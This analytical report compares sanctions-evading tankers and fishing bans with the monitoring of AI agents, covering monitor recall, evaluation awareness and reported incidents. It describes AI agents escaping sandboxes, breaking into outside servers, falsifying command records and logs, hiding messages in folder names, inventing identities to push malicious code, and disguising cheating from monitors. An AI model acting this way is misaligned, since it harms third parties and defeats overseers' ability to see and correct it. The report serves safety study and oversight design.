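Owners can also respond to enforcement by changing a ship's flag, and with it the ship's legal position. More than 80 vessels moved to the Russian flag between July and September 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), which summarises an Italian article. In April, 195 of the sanctioned tankers in Kaca and Pastucha's data had declared the Russian flag, more than any other flag. If the newcomers were all sanctioned tankers, they added about 40 percent to April's total.

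Shadow-fleet owners have long changed flags to confuse anyone tracking their ships. The average time between changes fell from 194 days in 2022 to 45 days in 2025. Of 295 Russian tankers sanctioned for the first time, 45 percent had a new flag within three months.

Registering a ship in Russia is legal and openly declares the ship's connection to Russia. But a ship properly on Russia's register is neither stateless nor falsely flagged, so European coast guards lose the legal grounds they have used most often for boarding. The owner gives up little by registering there. Britain and the United States ban Russian-flagged ships from their ports, but a tanker under their sanctions could not call there anyway.

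The move began soon after Britain seized the Smyrtos, which suggests that owners were looking for protection. Some may have had no other flag to move to, because registers such as Cameroon's were expelling their ships. Brunila had already found a strong drift towards Russia in data from February, when Russia had gained the equivalent of about 80 sanctioned ships from other flags and lost about four. The Russian flag does not always protect a ship, as the case of the Bella 1 shows.

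An analyst can correctly identify a tanker's name, route, cargo and flag and still have nobody to pass the case to.

### Do fishing bans keep boats out?

The best large-scale evidence on whether crews obey rules far from shore comes from marine protected areas, parts of the sea where governments restrict fishing and other activities. Two studies published in *Science* in July 2025 used the same kind of radar data to look for industrial fishing vessels in these areas, and their main findings seem to conflict.

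*Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*, from UC Santa Barbara, describes a study by Jennifer Raynor and colleagues of 1,380 areas that ban industrial fishing by law. They first searched 5 billion AIS positions from 2017 to 2021, then checked satellite radar images of the 455 areas with the most frequent coverage. They found about 5 fishing vessels per 100,000 square kilometres in these areas, compared with 42 in unprotected coastal waters, and found none in a quarter of the 455 areas.

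In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025) studied coastal protected areas of every kind from 2022 to 2024. They detected industrial fishing vessels in 47 percent of the areas, and two thirds of the detections matched no public AIS track. Beckwith gives the number of areas as 6,021 in *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*, a press release from the journal's publisher, but an article by two of the researchers gives it only as "more than 3,000".

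Both findings can be true, because many protected areas allow industrial fishing. Raynor's team chose areas where the law bans it. Seguin and colleagues grouped theirs by official management category, which describes an area's purpose and does not guarantee a ban.

The two studies also summarise the data differently. An area counts towards the 47 percent if a single vessel turned up in three years, while one vessel hardly changes an average density. Seguin and colleagues found that an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its category did, but a large area is more likely to contain at least one vessel simply because it is large. That cannot fully explain the finding, because they saw the same pattern in vessel density.

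Some of the evidence that areas are empty is weaker than it looks, including a result that UC Santa Barbara presents as further support. When Raynor's team added areas with as few as one radar image, the total rose to 638 areas and the share with no detections rose from 25 to 42 percent. This means that about 84 percent of the 183 added areas had no detections, but a few images of a small area will often show nothing even if boats fish there. For example, if boats fished a 1,000-square-kilometre area as heavily as unprotected waters, an image would contain 0.42 vessels on average, and about two images in three would be empty. Radar also misses most boats under 15 metres in every area.

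The ninefold difference in density is much too large for this to explain. The harder problem is that governments may have put the bans where few boats wanted to fish. Seguin and Mouillot, in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, think this is the main reason some areas are free of industrial fishing. They argue that governments choose waters that are remote, unproductive or very close to shore because this makes conservation targets easier to meet. Raynor accepts that her study cannot distinguish the effect of good enforcement from the effect of convenient placement.

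Comparing each area before and after its ban would help. If an area had 6 vessels per 100,000 square kilometres before the ban and 5 after it, while unprotected waters stayed at 42, nearly all of the difference would come from where the area was placed. If it had started at 40, most of the difference would come from the ban. A sharp drop in fishing at an area's edge would also point to the ban, because good fishing grounds seldom stop exactly at a legal boundary. Raynor's maps show industrial boats mostly avoiding the Carrington Point reserve off California, which suggests that the ban matters there, though one reserve is not enough to generalize from.

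Placement probably explains a good part of the result, and bans some of the rest. Neither study tests whether monitoring deters anyone, because both compare waters with different rules rather than different levels of monitoring. AIS missed almost 90 percent of the fishing vessels that radar found in Raynor's areas, compared with about three quarters in coastal waters generally, which suggests that crews who break a ban prefer not to be seen. But many of the missed vessels may just come from regions such as Southeast Asia, where AIS data are poor everywhere.

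### Does being seen matter on its own?

Sanctioned tankers give some idea of what happens when monitors find ships and nobody stops them. Kaca and Pastucha looked up 623 of them on public tracking sites between October 2025 and April 2026 and found 76 percent transmitting AIS signals. They infer that the operators either care little about detection or are broadcasting false positions. The share of Russia's crude exports carried by sanctioned tankers rose from 44 percent in the first three quarters of 2025 to 56 percent in February 2026. Part of that rise came from governments adding more ships to their sanctions lists, but the listed ships still found work.

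Putting a ship on a sanctions list raised costs even when no one boarded it. The cost of shipping a cargo of Russian crude from the Baltic to India rose from around $5 million in early January 2025 to about $8 million after the United States announced a large package of sanctions that month. Buyers also demanded bigger discounts. These effects usually faded within several months as traders found other ships and routes.

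A sanctions listing is still a legal penalty, but exposure alone may also work, because insurers, registers and buyers read the same tracking data as governments and may drop a suspicious ship without being ordered to. National Fisherman reports that evidence of illegal fishing in Costa Rica's Cocos Island National Park fell substantially after the authorities began tracking vessels by satellite and radar. But tracking also helps patrols find vessels, so the fall may reflect a greater fear of arrest. No study seems to have separated the effect of exposure from that of fear of arrest. A government could do so by publishing ships' tracks for a random selection of its protected areas while keeping patrols the same across all of its protected areas.

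MIR Online argues that greater visibility has changed the shadow fleet's tactics without ending its trade. That fits most of the evidence. Exposure probably has some effect on a ship that still needs a Western insurer or a reputable flag, but it can do little to a tanker with a Russian flag, a Russian insurer and a buyer who already knows where the oil came from.

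## How well do monitors of AI systems work when tested?

The same AI monitor can catch nearly all the misbehaviour in one test and miss almost a quarter of it in another. Researchers usually create the test cases by instructing an AI system to misbehave, so the results may not apply to a system that hides its misbehaviour on its own initiative. Similarly, the share of broadcasting ships that radar detects may not hold for silent ones. Developers also search records of what their systems did without such instructions, but nobody knows how many cases of misbehaviour those searches missed.

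Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand little about how well they work.

### What a monitor can read

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent deletes the test instead. A monitor could detect the deletion from four kinds of evidence.

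| Evidence | In this example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The command that deletes the test | The agent chooses the command, and other software records it |
| Outputs | A message to the user that the program now works | The agent writes it |
| Written reasoning | A note that deleting the test is quicker than fixing the program | The agent writes it |
| Internal activations | Patterns of numbers inside the model as it chooses the command | The model's own computation, which the developer records |

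In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that a language model serving as a monitor reads the agent's actions, the agent's written reasoning or both. They call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable.

Actions are the most reliable of the four, because the agent cannot delete a file without issuing a command. But the record of those actions is reliable only if it is protected from tampering. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings. The agents' written reasoning stayed transparent in these cases, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

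An action can also be ambiguous. Deleting a test is correct if the test is out of date, and the agent's written reasoning may reveal whether it deleted the test for that reason. However, the agent doesn't have to write down everything it works out. AISI measured how much models can work out without writing by giving them mathematics problems to solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the test reached only about 6 minutes. The test shows how much reasoning a model can now do without writing it down, but it doesn't show that models use this ability to hide anything.

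Activations are harder for a model to tailor to a reader, but interpreting them takes special tools, and usually only the developer has access. They sometimes reveal things that the reasoning leaves out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Its analyses also suggested that when the model took reckless actions to reach a user's goal, it was aware that it was doing something it should not. Both findings depend on whether the tools interpret the activations correctly.

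### Tests with instructed saboteurs

In one audit, Anthropic instructed three models to damage its AI development and mixed them with two ordinary models. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026) reports that a human auditor working with automated tools identified all three sabotage models with more than 97 percent confidence. The audit raised some false alarms about the ordinary models but classified neither as a threat. An automated auditor working alone found only one of the three sabotage models.

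Counted by model, the combined audit therefore had a recall of 3 out of 3 and a false-positive rate of 0 out of 2. The labels are reliable because Anthropic gave the instructions itself, but five models is a very small sample. An audit that caught only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight, and one that wrongly accused half of all ordinary models would still clear both one time in four.

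A monitor's measured recall also depends heavily on the test cases. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AISI study in which one retired monitor missed under 1 percent of instructed sabotage in standard tests but up to 23 percent when researchers prepared the cases better. A developer who reports 99 percent recall should therefore also explain where the test cases came from.

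The developer should also report the monitor's false-positive rate. Suppose agents issue a million innocent commands a week. A monitor that flags 1 in 1,000 of them produces 1,000 false alerts, while one that flags 1 in 20 produces 50,000, which is more than most companies have the staff to read.

### What developers see in everyday use

The blog ai.rud.is (2026) summarises how Anthropic monitors its own agents, as described in the company's August 2026 risk report. Roughly half of the text that agents processed passed through a monitor that read both the request and the response. A second stage then filtered out false positives and sent about 50 cases a week to researchers for manual review.

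Those researchers can work out the system's precision from the cases they review, but not its recall. Reading unflagged cases at random would help only if harmful actions were fairly common. If one case in 10,000 were harmful, a random sample of 50 would have about a 0.5 percent chance of including a harmful one.

Each stage can also lose cases that the stage before it caught. Suppose the monitor reads half of all activity, catches 90 percent of the harmful actions it reads, and the filter passes on 90 percent of those. The half is close to Anthropic's figure and the other two are invented. People would then see

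0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405

or about 40 percent of all harmful actions, even though each component looks good on its own. It therefore matters which part a developer has tested. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected an earlier risk report to make clear that its red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of the monitoring system and not the whole.

Anthropic's later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents. This monitoring is "offline", meaning it examines records after the agent has acted, so it can lead to an investigation but cannot stop the action.

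Anthropic also built a similar classifier, a program that sorts activity into acceptable and suspicious, for some of its training environments. If a developer penalises a model whenever the classifier flags it, the model may learn to avoid being flagged without giving up the behaviour that triggers the flags. Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it, but it is unclear from the announcement how well this worked.

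Unwanted actions appear to be rare in everyday use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the document that describes a new model's tests, reports them in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. Those actions served the user's task, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight. A rate of 0.01 percent would still mean 100 cases per million responses, and the figure includes only actions that the monitoring detected.

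### Incidents that nobody planned

Spontaneous misbehaviour is better evidence than instructed misbehaviour, but developers have few confirmed cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems while being tested on their hacking skills. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

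Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The search used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Even a monitor that correctly judged every transcript it was given would have missed the fourth incident, because that set was not among them.

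Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work at one minute each.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to measure recall well. A search that found only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The four also had clear signs of internet access, so the search may be worse at finding less obvious cases. And since Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude models, it may share some of their blind spots. A better test would use a sample that people had checked without seeing Claude's verdicts.

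AISI also had an incident when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. This rate is not comparable to the 0.01 percent from everyday use, because the models were different, a run contains many responses, and few users ask a model with its safeguards off to break into a network.

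Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why the model had acted as it did. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

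This is a problem for any monitor that relies on written reasoning. A monitor that reads "these people are part of the simulation" may accept the explanation and let the action through, because the reasoning is available in full but wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

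### When the system suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes all of these results harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

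Other published figures are much lower, mostly because they count something else.

| Model | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, before release | 96% | Cases in an AISI test in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Transcripts of an Anthropic audit in which the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a choice it made |
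| Mythos Preview, an earlier model | about 29% | Transcripts of Anthropic's main behavioural tests in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test |

The 43 percent figure comes from Anthropic's system card, which cheema (2026) analyses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. The same measure gave 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5, so the figure has risen, but not dramatically. According to cheema, the judge is itself a model, which makes these labels less certain than those in the sabotage audit.

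The figure for Mythos Preview comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Awareness of being tested was highest in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those that test whether a model resists being shut down. These scenarios are rare in ordinary work, so a model may well find them suspicious. Because awareness varies by scenario, transcripts with and without it contain different kinds of scenario, and comparing a model's behaviour between the two groups is misleading.

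When a model considers that it might be in a test in 96 percent of cases, evaluators can hardly compare its behavior with and without that suspicion, because only 4 cases in 100 are without it. If the model misbehaved in 3 percent of cases regardless of what it suspected, an evaluator would expect 0.12 incidents among those 4 and could conclude nothing from seeing none.

The 96 percent is in effect the model's recall at detecting tests. Whether the model could exploit it depends on its false-positive rate, meaning how often it suspects a test while doing real work. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96 percent of real tasks, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real work, so it could not reserve its good behaviour for tests. If it suspected a test in only 5 percent of real tasks, it could reserve its good behaviour for tests quite effectively.

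A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave better. Mythos 5 harmed real people when it wrongly concluded that the people it was attacking were simulated. If a model thinks a test is a harmless game, it may misbehave more in the test than it would elsewhere, and the test would then overstate the danger. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this effect, so readers don't know whether to adjust the results up or down.

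There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they know about a monitor. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. During AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) adds that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. More realistic tests should therefore help for a time, although a more capable model will presumably notice smaller flaws.

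### The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 look encouraging. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, and recorded how often models used files or login credentials from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

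A twelvefold fall is too large to dismiss as chance. Mythos 5.2 may respect limits better, or it may have recognised the test more often and behaved accordingly. Anthropic cautions that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

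The figures for Opus 5.5 are weak evidence that awareness was not the main reason for the low rates. On the measure that uses internal activations, Opus 5.5 showed less awareness than Mythos 5.2 (36 percent against 43), yet it left the sandbox about as rarely. If awareness were the main reason, the less aware model should probably have left more often. But this comparison covers only two models, which differ in other ways, and Anthropic measured awareness in a different set of tests.

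Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees, but complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then bases its risk ratings on "vibes".

### Are monitors losing ground?

AISI thinks AI models are becoming harder to monitor. *Loss of Oversight*, published by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues in May 2026, used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change, and warned that the foundations of that oversight would probably erode unless developers intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In AISI's tests, a monitor that read only actions missed more with recent models than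 with earlier ones. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a marked decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

None of this shows that the systems intend to evade their monitors. In its tests, AISI explicitly told models to control their written reasoning, and it has no figures on how often they do this in real use. A model that solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning may just be better at mathematics. The known incidents mostly involve models that pursued an assigned task too far, and Anthropic's monitoring found no evasion in everyday use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning.

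The evidence that monitors can see less than before is the stronger of the two, because AISI and the developers measured the decline directly. The lack of evidence that models intend to evade monitors is less reassuring than it may seem, because it comes partly from the same monitors, which would be least likely to detect a system that evaded them well. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter their logs, which is some evidence against the view that models have no inclination to evade oversight. But an agent that writes openly about changing a log is not hiding very carefully, and it may have treated the log as just another obstacle to finishing its task.

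An experiment could separate these explanations better than more transcripts would. Researchers could write two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one as close as possible to real work, and randomly assign which version a model gets in each run. If the model left its sandbox in 3 percent of the obvious tests and 6 percent of the realistic ones, about 750 runs of each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to check, perhaps from the model's activations, that it was less likely to classify the realistic version as a test.

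## Where does the comparison between ships and AI systems hold, and where does it fail?

Much of the evidence on whether findings from dark-vessel detection apply to AI systems comes from two incidents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks later, AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its hacking test and affected real people.

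According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. They found a way out and looked for material that would help them cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. All three spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts.

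AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

| Maritime finding | AI counterpart | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports fail first | An agent's messages, its written reasoning and any log it can edit | Weak |
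| Independent channels help | Network records, and other organisations' monitoring | Strong |
| Recall measured on cooperative targets misleads | Tests on agents that hide badly or not at all | Strong |
| Predictable checks are learned | Tests and reviews that an agent can anticipate | Untested |
| Detection needs a response | Staff who are ready to stop an agent | Strong |

### Which record does the target falsify?

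At sea, the crew's own broadcast is usually the first record to become unreliable. An AI agent's closest equivalent is its written reasoning, but in the OpenAI incident the agents falsified records of their actions instead. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases they found were small trials of the technique. The agents' reasoning remained candid and often described the deception.

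The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. They therefore tried to disguise their actions, although a scorer with the whole transcript could also have read their reasoning. In fact, OpenAI never checked transcripts when it scored the test.

This suggests a different version of the maritime finding, that a target falsifies whichever record it expects someone to check. Tanker crews falsify AIS because insurers and ports look at it. If the same holds for AI agents, they may reason candidly only until they expect their reasoning to count against them. One incident is weak evidence for that, but models are getting better at hiding their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models in AISI's tests were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled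 to do this over tens of thousands of words.

Accounts also differ on how much the agents damaged the records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, while Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one in those transcripts.

### Independent channels

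AISI learned of its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The behaviour had begun about three days earlier. When someone challenged the agent in public, it had edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but it could not undo the traffic it had already sent.

Hugging Face could also observe OpenAI's agents independently. According to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion and had begun to reconstruct it before the two companies shared what they knew. OpenAI's staff connected the break-in to their agents only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual requests to its systems.

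The case for independent channels is strong because several organisations found misbehaviour through them. But OpenAI estimates that its current monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, so a self-report could have given an earlier warning than Hugging Face's defences did. The known cases are also a biased sample, since an incident that no independent channel detected would probably not have become known.

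### Recall, and checks that agents can anticipate

There is better evidence for AI than for ships that recall falls when targets hide well. In the AISI study that Faisal reports, one monitor missed far more sabotage once the attacks were better prepared. The researchers could measure this because they had ordered the attacks themselves. Coast guards can't run the same test, because they can't have smugglers hide better and then check the detections against the ships' true positions.

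Other tests of AI monitors have the same weakness as testing radar on ships that broadcast. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. Passing this test is a useful minimum, but employees presumably report what is easy to notice. To test a monitor that detects cheating, AISI used examples that its staff had found by hand, and it rightly treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

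It is less clear whether agents learn to anticipate predictable checks. OpenAI's agents planned around a check they had read about, so published information can shape an agent's behaviour. But no published study seems to have assigned some AI agents to regular checks and others to random ones, as the Chilean trial did with fish vendors.

AI agents would also learn about checks differently from fish vendors. An agent often starts a task with no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't recall an inspection the way a vendor remembers that inspectors came last Wednesday. It would have to learn about checks through training, from documents or from other agents. Agents learned from one another at OpenAI, where roughly 1,200 of them shared over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Some left behind small programs that reported to the board how the scorer ran after those agents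 had finished, although the reports came too late to help the agents that left them.

### Seeing a problem and stopping it

OpenAI had warnings before the July break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that in May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, and the break-in began two weeks later.

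A partial response also failed quickly. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared store of software packages. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within a day or two, agents had reached the internet through another flaw.

AISI, by contrast, ended every run within an hour of its alert. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls, and was able to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Stopping one test in June might not have prevented OpenAI's later tests from going wrong in the same way. Still, the 27 June alert identified the right agents and changed little, much as European coast guards twice boarded the same tanker and let it sail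 on.

### What could play the part of the hull?

A crew cannot carry 100,000 tons of oil without a large steel hull, and the hull reflects radar whatever the crew broadcasts. An equivalent for AI would have to be a trace that the harmful act cannot avoid leaving, recorded somewhere the agent cannot reach. Changed files, network traffic and computing use are each such a trace for some kinds of harm.

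An agent that sabotages a program has to change it, and comparing the program with a copy stored elsewhere will reveal the change. Changes of this kind helped OpenAI's responders find and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. But an agent can steal a secret by reading it, without changing any file. In a busy software project, a harmful edit also sits among thousands of legitimate ones, so reviewers who see that a file has changed still have to determine whether the change is harmful.

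Monitoring network traffic works best against large thefts. If a company limits a system to sending out 10 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte file (roughly 1,000 gigabytes) would take 100 days and use the whole allowance every day. But a 20-character password can fit in almost any message. OpenAI's agents communicated by creating folders on a service they were allowed to use and writing their messages in the folder names.

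Encryption does not hide everything. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a system that recognised which agent had produced a stretch of encrypted traffic, scoring 0.866 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But traffic alone does not identify the program or person behind it. AISI's alert is less reassuring because the agent had used Tor, which is conspicuous, to get round restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The same messages might have raised no alarm over an ordinary connection. The security team had spotted an attempt to hide, which is more like noticing a gap in a ship's AIS signal than seeing its hull.

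A model cannot run without processors, and a data centre can meter their use without relying on the agent. Metering could reveal an unauthorised copy of a model that ran for weeks, but not an agent that deleted a database in a fraction of a second during an approved task. Heavy use can also have an innocent explanation. The detector in *CryptoCatch* (2026) uses traffic on a campus network to find cryptocurrency mining, which takes a lot of computing power, but it cannot distinguish researchers' mining from illicit mining.

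All three traces lose their value if the agent can alter the record. A tanker's crew cannot log in to the satellite that observes the ship, but an AI agent may be able to access the systems that monitor it. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's own security monitoring tool. If an agent could switch off such sensors or feed them false data, the monitor would again depend on what the agent chose to report.

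AI systems leave no single trace that is as hard to hide as a ship's hull. The closest equivalents are the outgoing data in a large data theft and the changed files in sabotage, provided that a separate system records them. Records held by outsiders such as Hugging Face are harder for an agent to reach, but they show nothing until the agent is already acting on someone else's systems.

### What the AI overseer has that a coast guard lacks

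A developer can record everything an AI agent writes and every command it issues, but nobody has comparable records from the bridge of a shadow-fleet tanker. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of the message board, and could trace well over 95 percent of a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them.

Investigators can have a record without understanding it, though. The three investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis and still could not check much of it by hand. A monitor can also read a harmful action and miss its significance. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only actions, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try.

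The developer can also run the same system again under different conditions. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. A coast guard cannot repeat a voyage many times with the same crew and different instructions. Developers can also examine a model's internal activations, and a coast guard has nothing similar to examine.

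Finally, a developer can stop its own system without asking a flag state or going to court. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. This power covers only machines the developer controls, so Hugging Face had to shut the agents out of its own servers. A developer may also hesitate to interrupt work it wants finished, which is a weaker obstacle than the law of the sea but was enough on 27 June.

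### What favours the target

An AI system may recognise a test, as the high rates of evaluation awareness in recent models suggest. It can also be one of many copies that behave alike. Of the 533 agents active on OpenAI's message board while the attack was growing, over 90 percent joined in. Tankers have different owners and crews, so a weakness in one does not imply that hundreds of others share it on the same day.

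Monitors can share weaknesses in the same way. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions will together miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem because they analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

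Agents also act faster than ships. A loaded tanker takes days or weeks to reach its buyer, so an analyst with yesterday's image may still have time to alert the port. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40, and by about 16:00 another was running its own commands there. A developer who reviewed transcripts once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

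The last difference is that penalising a model for what a monitor flags may teach it to hide. Suppose a model sometimes cheats openly during training and sometimes in disguise, and the monitor catches only the open cases. Penalising those cases lowers the model's score for open cheating, while disguised cheating still raises it, so training favours disguise. Coast guards also leave the better-hidden ships operating, but they do not adjust a crew's habits after every voyage the way training repeatedly adjusts a model.

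It remains uncertain how strong this effect is in practice. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) links flawed rewards to reasoning that is harder to monitor. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that such probing increased during one training run. This finding shows that training can teach unwanted behaviour by accident, but it does not show that training teaches concealment.

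### One million actions

Suppose a monitor reviews one million agent actions, ten of them harmful, with the same 47 percent recall and 3.72 percent false-positive rate as the rule for finding deliberate AIS gaps. These maritime figures only illustrate the arithmetic and are not an estimate of how well any AI monitor works.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.7 | 5.3 | 10 |
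| Harmless | 37,200 | 962,790 | 999,990 |

On average, the monitor catches between four and five harmful actions and raises about 37,200 false alerts, or roughly 7,900 for each correct one. At a minute per alert, reviewing them all would take one person about 620 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work. For half the alerts to be correct without catching fewer harmful actions, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 213,000 harmless actions.

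Real AI monitors can raise far fewer alerts than this. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most about one alert per 20,000 sessions. Staff can review 1,000 alerts, but they still cannot count the cases the monitor missed.

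The example also shows why it matters that copies of a model behave alike. If the ten harmful actions are unrelated, the monitor has a 99.8 percent chance (1 − 0.53¹⁰) of catching at least one, which may be enough to start an investigation. If ten copies do the same thing in the same way, the monitor may catch all of them or none, in which case the chance falls to 47 percent.

### Do AI systems evade anyone on purpose?

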